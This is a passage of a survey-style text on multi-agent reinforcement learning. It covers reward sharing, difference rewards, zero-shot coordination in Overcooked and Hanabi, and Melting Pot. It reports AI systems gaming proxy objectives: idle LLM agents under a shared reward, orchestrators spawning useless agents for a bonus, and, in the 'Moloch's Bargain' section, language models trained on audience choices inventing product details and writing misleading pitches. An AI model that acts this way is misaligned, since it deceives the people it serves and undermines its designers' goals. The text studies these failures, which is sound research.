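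In tests on this network, ordinary learners settled at the 80-minute equilibrium, while D3C agents came close to the best average commute. D3C agents also had shorter average commutes across 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox. In five-player Clean Up, they earned more than selfish agents, both as a group and individually. They took turns cleaning and eating, and every agent ended with a positive return.

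### What sharing can and cannot reach

Gemp and colleagues designed D3C to raise the total reward. Kwon and colleagues replaced that total with other group objectives, such as equality or low emissions, and examined which objectives agents could achieve by sharing rewards.

They worked out the answer exactly for a version of the prisoner's dilemma with two players. Each chooses a number between 0 and 1. Player 1's loss is x₁² + (x₂ − 1)², so it wants its own number low and the other's high, and player 2's loss mirrors this. Selfish players both choose 0 and lose 1 each. If both chose ½, they would lose only ½ each. When player 1 keeps a share a of its loss and player 2 keeps a share b, setting the slope of each player's mixed loss to zero gives

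x₁ = (1 − b)/(a + 1 − b) and x₂ = (1 − a)/(b + 1 − a).

Both players choose numbers below ½ if a and b add up to more than 1, and above ½ if they add up to less than 1. No sharing matrix can therefore lead player 1 to choose 0.2 and player 2 to choose 0.8. D3C still came fairly close to unreachable targets when they lay near the reachable region. The limit disappears if agents may discard part of their losses instead of passing all of them on.

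Sharing fails completely in two other cases. In a simple zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, no budget-balanced sharing matrix moved the players towards the equilibrium. And if all the agents already have the same reward, any mixture of their rewards is that same reward, so a designer cannot use D3C to give a different goal to a group trained on a team reward.

On the road network, Kwon and colleagues tried four group objectives: short commutes, equal commutes, both together, and low carbon emissions. For emissions, they assumed that each tree offsets one car, and placed one tree beside each old route and two beside the shortcut. Two cars on the shortcut and one on each old route would then produce no net emissions, but the average commute would rise from 65 to 67.5 minutes. D3C met the emissions and equality objectives but made the drivers' commutes longer. Equality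 alone is a poor objective here because it is fully met even when all four drivers need 80 minutes.

Unexpectedly, agents trained for both short and equal commutes ended up with shorter commutes than agents trained for short commutes alone. Kwon and colleagues think the equality term made the best solution easier to find.

### Welfare, equity and unfamiliar partners

Kwon and colleagues compared three group objectives for D3C in Clean Up. Welfare is the total reward. Equity is minus the sum of the distances between each agent's reward and the average reward, so the best possible score is 0. The third objective is the sum of welfare and equity.

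Some invented numbers show how they differ for seven agents:

| Outcome | Welfare | Equity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cleans or eats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two clean, five eat 14 apples each | 70 | −40 | 30 |
| All take turns and eat 9 apples each | 63 | 0 | 63 |

Welfare favours the permanent cleaners, and equity cannot distinguish a fair harvest from no harvest at all. Only the sum favours taking turns.

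The training results partly followed this pattern. With welfare plus equity as the objective, D3C produced about as much reward as a plain team reward and distributed it much more evenly. With equity alone, the agents received equal rewards but harvested few apples. They also harvested few with welfare alone, which does not fit the table. The welfare objective was sound, but D3C failed to achieve it in this version of the game, although it had done so with five players in the earlier study. Kwon and colleagues ran each condition with only three random seeds, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

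Kwon and colleagues then placed the trained agents with partners they had never met, as the test collection Melting Pot does. Some of these partners always cleaned, some never did, some took turns, and some cleaned only if others did. The agents trained on welfare plus equity had the highest mean score across these scenarios, beating both agents trained on a plain team reward and agents trained in the test scenarios themselves. The researchers had included this last group as an upper limit without being sure that its training had found the best policy, and its lower score suggests that it had not.

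Team-reward training tends to lack held-out evaluations like this one. A plausible explanation for the result is that an agent that takes turns has practised both jobs, so it can clean among freeloaders and eat among cleaners, while a permanent harvester can do only the second. If this is right, a fairness term in the reward also protected the agents from overfitting to the agents they trained with.

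However, Kwon and colleagues only suspect that turn-taking was the cause. They also suggest that sharing rewards may have produced a more varied group of training partners, or that the agents did best with strangers who resembled those partners. Training agents to take turns without any reward sharing could separate these explanations. So far the finding comes from three seeds of one game, and the study was not designed to show it.

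### Why a team reward can leave an agent idle

A team reward can produce unfair roles that still get the work done, but it can also produce a "lazy agent" that does almost nothing. When its teammates succeed, the lazy agent receives the full reward, and training reinforces whatever it was doing, even standing still. Hughes and colleagues note that these undeserved rewards become a bigger problem as the group grows.

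Guo and colleagues measured how much reward sharing works best in nine games. They varied the weight an agent gives to a teammate's reward relative to its own, from 0 (individual reward) to 1 (team reward). The table gives the average return in four of the games. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents strip a patch bare. In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together. In Gift Refinement, tokens gain value when agents give them away.

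| Game | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Clean Up, the team reward did far better than individual rewards but reached little more than half the best result. Because agents with a full team reward have no conflict of interest, the shortfall must come from learning. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the credit-assignment problem of a shared reward, though they did not test this separately. Returns at the middle settings varied a lot between runs (1,780 ± 340 at ½), so the best ratio is uncertain. It also differs by game, since Harvest and Gift Refinement needed full sharing.

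Difference rewards address credit assignment directly. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2021), in *SAT-MARL*, trace the idea to a 2002 paper by Wolpert and Tumer. If G is the result for the group, agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(what happened) − G(what would have happened if agent i had taken a default action).

Suppose three agents share an orchard. Six apples grow if at least one agent cleans the river, and none grow otherwise. Each harvester can pick up to four. Agent A cleans, B harvests and C does nothing, so the group gets four apples. The default action is to do nothing.

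| Reward | A cleans | B harvests | C does nothing | C, if it picks the last two apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Team | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Difference | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

A receives nothing for essential work under individual rewards, and C receives as much as the others for idling under the team reward. The difference reward avoids both problems. A and B each receive 4, because without either one the group would have had no apples. C receives 0, because the group would still have had four apples without it. The formula subtracts an amount that does not depend on what C does, so C can raise its difference reward only by raising the group's result by the same amount.

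The same calculation removes the incentive to take the shortcut in Braess's paradox. With the drivers split evenly, the four commutes total 260 minutes. If one driver stayed at home, the other three would total 185, so that driver's difference reward is −75. Taking the shortcut would cut the driver's own commute to 50 minutes but raise the total to 265, which would lower the reward to −80.

Difference rewards have drawbacks too. If A and C both clean, each earns 0 for it, because either one alone would have been enough. More importantly, the reward requires calculating what would have happened without the agent's action. A simulator can rerun a day without one driver, but this is impossible in a real city, so in practice the second term is often an estimate with its own errors.

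Another approach is to search for a useful reward for each agent. In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, Liu, Singh and colleagues kept the team reward as the measure of success but let each of two agents learn a separate reward to guide its planning. In one task, one agent had to gather food while the other repaired a shelter that kept breaking. The agents did better with separate rewards than when both used the team reward, and their roles were clearer than when they had to share one learned reward.

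### Idle agents in teams of language models

Recent systems split a task among several copies of a language model and often reward them all for the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists free-riding under a shared reward as one of five recurring failures.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system that solves mathematics problems with two agents. One plans and checks progress, and the other is supposed to carry out the calculations. The only reward is for the final answer, and every turn of the conversation gets the same credit. After training, the second agent often wrote nothing or repeated the plan.

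Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's message and recording how much the next message changed. At the start, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the calculating agent's influence fell almost to zero.

Performance suffered as well, though less dramatically. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

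| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, prompted only | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, ReMA training | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Single agent, trained | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, with the remedy of Zhang and colleagues | 58.4 | 62.5 |

ReMA training raised the average, but the pair still did worse than one agent trained alone. An instruction not to give trivial replies helped only a little. On one benchmark of 500 problems, it raised the score from 74.4 to 75.6 per cent, a difference of six problems.

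Besides the team reward, another cause was ReMA's training method, which divides the learning signal by the number of turns in the conversation. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight. Conversations with an idle agent tended to be shorter early in training, so the method reinforced them more. Zhang and colleagues say the method also favours short conversations when the answer is wrong, but their formula implies the reverse, because the same division doubles the penalty on each turn of the shorter one. Their explanation therefore seems sound mainly for problems the agents get right.

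Their remedy drops the division and gives extra credit to messages that influence what follows. It also trains the calculating agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that makes a correct answer more likely. Removing any of these parts lowered the scores. Some of the tests were small, however. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 20 to 13.3 per cent was a difference of two problems.

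Extra credit for influence is itself a proxy, since a message can change the next one without improving it. The 2026 survey describes a similar risk in systems where one model, the orchestrator, assigns work to others. If the orchestrator's reward includes a simple bonus for parallel work, it may start extra agents that do nothing useful. Such a bonus can reward the use of idle agents, which a team reward can merely fail to penalise.

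### Where the group objective comes from

Reward sharing, difference rewards and credit for influence all help a group maximise the group objective G, whether or not G is what the designer wants. In the StarCraft battles, a difference reward based on damage would have credited each unit with the extra damage it gained by letting enemy shields recover, so better credit assignment could have made the shield-farming more efficient.

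Ritz and colleagues observe that in industrial systems, credit assignment methods improve cooperation but do not explicitly deal with requirements such as avoiding side effects. In their simulated factory, they added separate penalties for collisions and for ignoring an emergency signal, but this approach helps only with requirements that someone has thought to list.

Kwon and colleagues wrote their group objectives by hand and acknowledge that a real system would need goals that reflect what its users value. They suggest learning the objective from human feedback. That would replace a hand-written proxy with a learned one, and Gao and colleagues' curves show that optimising hard against a learned reward can eventually reduce performance on the objective it stands in for. In a group, every agent would be optimising against the same errors in that reward.

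Even a measure of cooperation can fail this way. Guo and colleagues measured cooperation in the Harvest games by counting the apples left on the map, because selfish agents strip the patches bare. On the open map, agents they trained to strongly prefer others' rewards over their own earned 255, compared with 420 under a team reward. Some of these agents left apples for others, so the group looked more cooperative by that count even though it ate less.

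## Overcooked and Hanabi: agents trained only with copies of themselves

In the cooking game Overcooked and the cooperative card game Hanabi, the players share one score, which measures what the designers want from the task. Hanabi agents trained by self-play score close to the maximum when paired with a copy of themselves, yet some fail almost completely with anyone else. Training raised their score with a copy, but the designers wanted agents that play well with people or with agents from other training runs. Playing well with an unfamiliar partner on the first attempt is called zero-shot coordination.

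### How a private convention forms

Suppose two players each choose A or B at the same moment, without communicating. Both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. An agent that chooses A with probability p and plays with a copy of itself earns, on average,

p² + (1 − p)².

This is lowest at p = ½, where it is 0.5, and rises to 1 at either end. An agent that starts at p = 0.51 therefore gains by choosing A more often, and one that starts at 0.49 gains by choosing B more often. Every training run ends with a perfect score, but chance determines whether the agent learns to always choose A or always choose B.

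The table shows what happens when player 1 comes from one run and player 2 from another.

| | Player 2 from run 1 (A) | Player 2 from run 2 (A) | Player 2 from run 3 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run 1 (A) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 from run 2 (A) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 from run 3 (B) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Lanctot and colleagues use a matrix like this to measure joint-policy correlation. If D is the average score on the diagonal, where the two players learned together, and O is the average everywhere else, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D. Here D is 1 and O is 2/6, so the loss is 67 per cent. With many runs, about half of the mixed pairs would match, so the loss would be close to 50 per cent.

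On the smallest of their laser-tag maps, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, which gives the loss of 34.2 per cent mentioned earlier. On two larger maps, where the agents saw less of their surroundings, the losses were 62.5 and 71.7 per cent.

Self-play has produced very strong players of competitive games, but in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why that success may not extend to cooperative games. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that prepares for the best possible opponent can only benefit if the opponent makes a mistake. In one of their examples, an agent plans for a result of 3 and gets 7 when the opponent errs. When the players share a reward, a partner's mistake hurts both, so an agent that relies on its partner's best reply to earn 8 may end up with 1.

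### Overcooked with human partners

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked with five kitchens. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it. Both earn a reward of 20 for each delivery.

| Layout | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily get in each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs |
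| Coordination Ring | The cooks share a narrow loop and can collide |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can deliver a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | It helps to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them round |

The researchers trained separate agents for each kitchen. Some learned by self-play, others learned in a population of three agents that trained with one another, and a third kind trained with a model of human play. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half of the recordings to train this model to copy the players' choices. They used the other half to train a separate "proxy human", which they kept for testing.

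In most kitchens, the third kind of agent began training in self-play and gradually switched to training with the human model. Agents that started with a competent human model often let it do all the work and never learned to cook, like the lazy agents in teams with a shared reward.

The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, but with the proxy human they struggled to match a simple imitation of human play. Agents trained with the human model did much better. Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model earned more than both other kinds in three kitchens and about as much as the better of those two kinds in the rest. In some cases, a person and one of these agents also did significantly better than two people playing together.

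The overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) when games in which the person was not trying to cooperate were excluded. With those games included, it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Carroll and colleagues think the advantage was smaller than in simulation because people adapted to the agents, which the proxy human could not do.

The researchers also watched the games and saw that the self-play agents in Asymmetric Advantages used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for a soup there while their human partners filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually stuck to one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way.

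### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

The human model behaves less predictably than a self-play agent, so training with it exposes the learner to more situations. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether this exposure could explain the benefit, regardless of whether the model resembles people. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found strong support for it. They trained ten agents for each kitchen by ordinary self-play. They then trained ten more that also played only with copies of themselves, but started each practice game from a situation that had come up when different agents from the group played together. The table gives the average scores.

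| Layout | Self-play, with a copy | Self-play, with others | Varied starts, with a copy | Varied starts, with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Training from varied starting situations cut the share of the score lost with new partners from 64 to 24 per cent in Counter Circuit and from 31 to about 4 per cent in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, the agents still lost a quarter of their score. The agents had never trained with a different partner, so many of the failures must have come from situations they had not practised. The test was somewhat favourable, however, because the starting situations came from the same ten agents that later played together.

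The Asymmetric Advantages kitchen also shows a limit of cross-play as a test, because agents from different training runs can share a habit that people do not have. Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents did no worse there when they swapped partners, but Carroll and colleagues had seen self-play agents fail in the same kitchen with people who used both pots. The comparison is indirect, since the two groups trained their agents separately.

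A small game by Gessler and colleagues separates the two problems. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each with two numbered bulbs. Whichever button she presses, Bob can identify the animal by whether the lit bulb's number is odd or even. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner. More experience would not solve the game with A and B, because it cannot reveal which letter a stranger will choose.

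### Hanabi and the use of symmetry

Private conventions are far more useful in Hanabi, and so more damaging with a new partner. Players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to lay out five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and three misplayed cards end the game. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a code that no human would immediately understand.

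Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how much such codes lower scores when agents play with unfamiliar partners. They trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a leading self-play method at the time, varying the network design and random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with one another.

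Other-Play is a training method meant to help agents coordinate with partners they haven't trained with. It relies on a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that change nothing important. The paper illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The nine levers are interchangeable but the tenth is unique, so two agents trained separately with Other-Play can both find it and earn 0.9.

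Self-play looks for the policy with the highest return J(π₁, π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the parts that the two players follow. Other-Play maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the game's symmetries. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so a preference for any one of them earns 0.11 in training as well. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours separately for each player. A code in which red means "play your newest card" then stops working, because the partner may see the red hint as blue. A hint that simply identifies the blue cards keeps its meaning.

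| Training | With the training partner | With other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether a card is playable or can be discarded. It improved cross-play slightly more than Other-Play did, probably because it encouraged agents to rely on what hints actually reveal. Combining the two worked best and barely lowered the self-play score.

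Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85 per cent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so this form of cross-play greatly overestimated how well it would play with people.

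Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on the labels it shuffles. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that shuffling the colours does not change. Other-Play also does not help in the game with A and B. Because φ swaps the letters half the time, every policy averages 0.5, and training favours none of them.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a related gap in the theory behind Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues had argued was the best method for designers who cannot agree on labels in advance. Two runs of Other-Play can reach different solutions that score equally well on its objective but do not work together. Treutlein and colleagues added a rule for breaking such ties and proved that the new method is optimal for the formal problem. They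 concluded that the formal problem must not capture the field's goal, since the field had set out to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

### Comparing the remedies

A designer who cannot list a game's symmetries can vary the training partners instead. Lanctot and colleagues trained policies in levels, starting with random play. Each policy learned to respond to a mixture of policies from the levels up to its own. On the largest laser-tag map, this raised the average reward for mixed pairs from 5.71 to 15.90, while the average for pairs that had trained together fell only from 20.15 to 18.72. The proportion of reward lost by mixing pairs therefore fell from 71.7 to 15.0 per cent.

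Training with several partners isn't enough. Carroll and colleagues' population of three did poorly with people, and Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi without success. Agents that learn together can settle on a convention of their own, which may be why these populations failed. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues instead trained an agent with self-play agents and copies of them saved earlier in their training, which stand in for less skilled players. They called this method Fictitious Co-Play. In Overcooked, the resulting agent scored significantly higher with people than self-play agents, agents from ordinary populations and agents trained with a model of human play. People also preferred it as a partner.

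Training with varied partners can teach an agent to adapt. Suppose the game with A and B is repeated for ten rounds, and half the partners always choose A and half always choose B. An agent that sticks to one letter averages 5 points. An agent that guesses in the first round and then copies its partner's last choice averages 9.5. In self-play, an agent gains nothing by learning to do this, because sticking to one letter already earns the full 10 points with a copy.

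Unlike the other two remedies, human data can show which of several equally good conventions people use. Collecting it is expensive, and a model built from a few games may be poor, as Carroll and colleagues' models were in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Their models also never learned during a game, so agents trained with them could not learn to take advantage of a person's ability to adapt.

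Gessler and colleagues compared several remedies in harder kitchens, where only one cook can see which recipe is needed. In the table's first column, a cook can give up some reward to press a button that reveals the recipe to both. In the second, the cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct, and in the third they have to work out the recipe from each other's actions. Each cell gives an agent's average score when paired with a copy of itself, then with agents from other training runs.

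| Training | Recipe button | Delivery feedback only | Actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154, −55 | 145, −81 | 172, 36 |
| Self-play with varied starts | 156, −17 | 161, −55 | 170, 112 |
| Other-Play | 122, 4 | 121, −3 | 149, 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64, 46 | 35, 6 | 22, 1 |

Varied starts still helped considerably when the cooks could learn from each other's actions, but not enough in the other two kitchens. The self-play agents had learned private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and when a new partner misread them, the pair repeatedly made wrong deliveries. With Fictitious Co-Play, scores fell less when partners changed but were low with every partner. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population for this method, and a larger one might do better.

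### Results from 2025 and 2026

Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on many kitchens, so that it would have to learn more general ways of working together. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this using only self-play in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agents cooperated successfully with people and unfamiliar agents in kitchens they had never seen. The researchers saw this as a challenge to the view that self-play is insufficient.

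*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that training in varied environments did not always prevent agents from developing private conventions. In one task, two agents had to meet at either of two goals. When tested with new partners and new goal positions, agents trained by self-play in many environments scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

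The CECP method first trains several self-play agents across many generated kitchens. It then trains a new agent with six of them, including copies saved early and midway through training. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do. Without this prediction task, its cross-play scores were clearly lower.

CECP had the highest average cross-play score in the five original kitchens, although it had not trained in them and most of the competing methods had. In a study with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than five other methods in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and participants rated it the most adaptable. The study did not include an agent trained on human data. The results also don't show that more varied partners are always better. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation,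 CECP's partners averaged 0.299, close to the 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play and well below the 0.429 for another method that CECP outperformed.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that training with varied, imperfect partners reduced collisions with people in Overcooked, though agents generally still scored lower with people than with other agents. In *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the game to five players and found that their method also beat self-play when a whole team had to work with unfamiliar collaborators.

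*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in Hanabi. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people and over 23 for the best specialised agents in self-play. When two different models played together, their score was between the scores that each achieved with copies of itself, without the collapse that Hu and colleagues had seen.

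A likely reason is that these models had not learned the game by playing with copies of themselves. They had probably learned its rules and common strategies from similar human writing, so they would have shared more conventions. Ramesh and colleagues' models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher. The study's results also do not show whether training language models together on the game's score would bring private codes back.

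### Melting Pot and the case for generalists

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) turned testing with unfamiliar partners into a standard procedure. They call the physical part of a game, including its map and rules, the substrate. Agents may train on the substrate without limit, and are then tested on it with a background population of agents they have never met. The original collection has more than 80 such test scenarios, ranging from pure competition to pure cooperation.

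The researchers give the example of a maker of self-driving cars that cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Some scenarios therefore place a few tested agents among many strangers, where they may need to fit in with local customs, and others place a few strangers among many tested agents. In a third kind, every player is a copy of one tested policy, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way. The main score is the average return of the tested agents, but evaluators can also record how the strangers fare, which would reveal harm that the tested agents' rewards don't measure.

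Leibo and colleagues say that trained agents should be generalists. They draw each tested player independently from the trained population, so training cannot fix in advance who does which job. Suppose a group in Clean Up has learned to have two permanent cleaners and five harvesters. Seven players drawn independently from these policies would include no cleaner about 9.5 per cent of the time and only one about 27 per cent of the time. Seven copies of a harvester would eat nothing once the river filled with waste. Agents can still divide the work, but each has to choose its role by watching the others.

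This rule is designed to penalise a fixed division of labour, even one that served its own team well. That is reasonable for cars that mix with other traffic, but less so for factory robots that always work in the same group. Leibo and colleagues also found that agents trained on the group's total reward were often less robust with unfamiliar agents than those trained on individual rewards. This supports Hughes and colleagues' objection that a team reward makes agents overfit to their teammates, although some group objectives do better, as with the welfare-plus-equity agents in Clean Up.

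### Whether the objective was wrong

Gessler and colleagues treat most of the losses in the original Overcooked as failures of generalisation. On this view, the reward is correct, but the agent has trained in too few situations, as in ordinary overfitting. Designers can then keep the reward, and even self-play, as long as they vary the starting positions, kitchens or partners.

The other view is that the choice of training partners is part of the specification. If J(π, ρ) is the return of policy π with partner ρ, the designer wants a high average of J(π, ρ) over the partners the agent will actually meet. Self-play instead maximises J(π, π), even though every soup or card earns the correct reward. Other-Play fits this view because it changes the objective but not the game's reward. Hu and colleagues point out that the 0.9 lever is the only lever that methods designed to maximise a team's self-play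 score would never choose. Better optimisation of J(π, π) would only make agents more certain to avoid it.

If this second view is right, designers must choose which partners to include in training and how often each appears, and that choice can be incomplete, just as a reward can. For example, a population of only experts leaves out beginners.

Training from varied starts removed most of the loss with strangers in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so those were largely failures of generalisation. It removed none of the loss in the kitchen where agents received feedback only for deliveries. The average gap there was 220 points before and 230 after. Designers can use the same experiment to diagnose a failure. They can keep training an agent only with copies of itself, but in more situations. If it then does well with strangers, more varied practice may be all it needs. Otherwise, they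 will have to change the training partners or the objective.

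## Competing sellers and candidates: profit and approval as the reward

The players of Overcooked and Hanabi shared a score that measured what their designers wanted. A seller's reward is sales or profit, which depends on a buyer's interests only through the buyer's decisions. A buyer who makes a purchase because they believe a false claim, or because they have no cheaper option, gives the seller the same reward as a satisfied buyer.

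In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The trained models won more often, and in most cases their texts also became more misleading or inflammatory. The title refers to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

### Training on an audience's choices

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two models with about 8 billion parameters each, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and posts about news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source text. A third model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters described in short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two texts, gave its thoughts and chose one.

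In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two drafts from the same source. The method then trains the model on the draft that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that led to that draft, and discards the other. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the drafts.

El and Zou then set each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per setting. To measure harm, they had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each text. For sales, the question was whether the pitch would probably count as an unfair or deceptive business practice, and for "disinformation" it was only whether the text contained numbers that were not in the source. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50 per cent, in percentage points.

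| Setting and model | Gain | Kind of text counted | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Added numbers | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| | | Populist language | 26.69 | 29.87 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Added numbers | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| | | Populist language | 23.02 | 24.97 |
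| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Added numbers | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.86 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Added numbers | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Success and harm are only loosely linked. Llama's social media posts became more popular but contained fewer added numbers. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches gained less than 0.1 points, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent. This is a 57 per cent relative increase, but only about five more pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou repeated the judging three times but not the training, so some of these differences may be due to chance in a single training run.

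The paper's abstract makes the link between sales and deception look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent.

### Why approval can favour a false claim

In one example, the product was a case for a sports watch, and its description did not mention silicone. The untrained model's pitch left the material out. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch praised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft, flexible silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not tell that the silicone was invented.

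A short calculation shows how this can spread. Suppose a share q of drafts contains an invented detail, and a draft with one beats a draft without one with probability w. If training keeps the winner of each pair, the share among the kept drafts is

q² + 2q(1 − q)w,

or about 2wq when q is small. With w = 0.6, an invented detail that appeared in 1 per cent of drafts appears in about 1.2 per cent of the kept ones. Nobody in the audience has to like being misled. They only have to find specific claims a little more appealing. If w is below one half, the share falls, which may be what happened with Llama's posts.

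Under this simple model, one round of selection can at most double the share. Rejection fine-tuning more than doubled Qwen's share of added numbers on social media, from 1.66 to 3.97 per cent, so Qwen probably also learned something broader, such as a tendency to add precise-sounding detail.

The simulated claw that hovered in front of the camera benefited from the same weakness, because its judges also rewarded what they could see. The prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source, but the training signal did not depend on following it.

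### Simulated customers and real competition

El and Zou checked one of their results with people. In 925 choices between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama, participants preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2 per cent of the time, close to the 55.9 per cent in simulation. The reported significance is somewhat overstated because it treats the 925 answers as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs. The test supports the claim that the training made pitches more persuasive, but it does not show that people preferred the false ones. Customers in a real shop can also return products, and El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

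The harm depended on the simulated audience. In a second set of experiments, the characters had only an age, sex, education level, income and urban or rural home. Win rates rose by about as much as with the first audience, or more. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose, by 18 and 19 per cent on average, but added numbers in election texts did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Across the 20 combinations of model, training method and kind of harm, harm fell in 7 with this audience and in 2 with the first.

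The experiments do not isolate the effect of competition. Both drafts in each training pair came from the same model, and no rival seller adapted to what that model wrote. A monopolist that asked its customers which of two pitches they preferred would have trained its model the same way. To show that competition adds to the harm, researchers would have to compare this training with training on separate ratings of each draft, or with training against rivals that keep learning, as the hide-and-seek teams did.

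Competition could still matter outside the experiment, because a firm that refuses to train its models this way may lose customers to one that does. Model providers can limit such training. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Pricing programs that learn from each other

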